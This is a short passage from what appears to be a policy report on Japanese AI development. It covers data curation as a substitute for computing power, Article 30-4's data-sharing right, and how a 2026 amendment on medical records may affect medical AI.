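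Developers can also improve their models by carefully selecting and cleaning the text they already have. Stanford HAI credits this work for OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matching the much larger Grok 4 on several tests. The approach suits Japan, which has limited computing power. The right to pass cleaned data on to other developers, which Article 30-4 added in 2019, may help Japanese firms more than the right to copy more web pages.

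Medical records are the other case where the law is a serious obstacle, because more computing power cannot make up for 30,000 scans that hospitals are not allowed to share. The 2026 amendment could therefore affect Japanese medical AI more than general chatbots. Its main provisions are not yet in force, so it cannot have had a measurable effect on either. Any growth in investment or use before they take effect has other causes, except where companies are acting in anticipation of the new rules.
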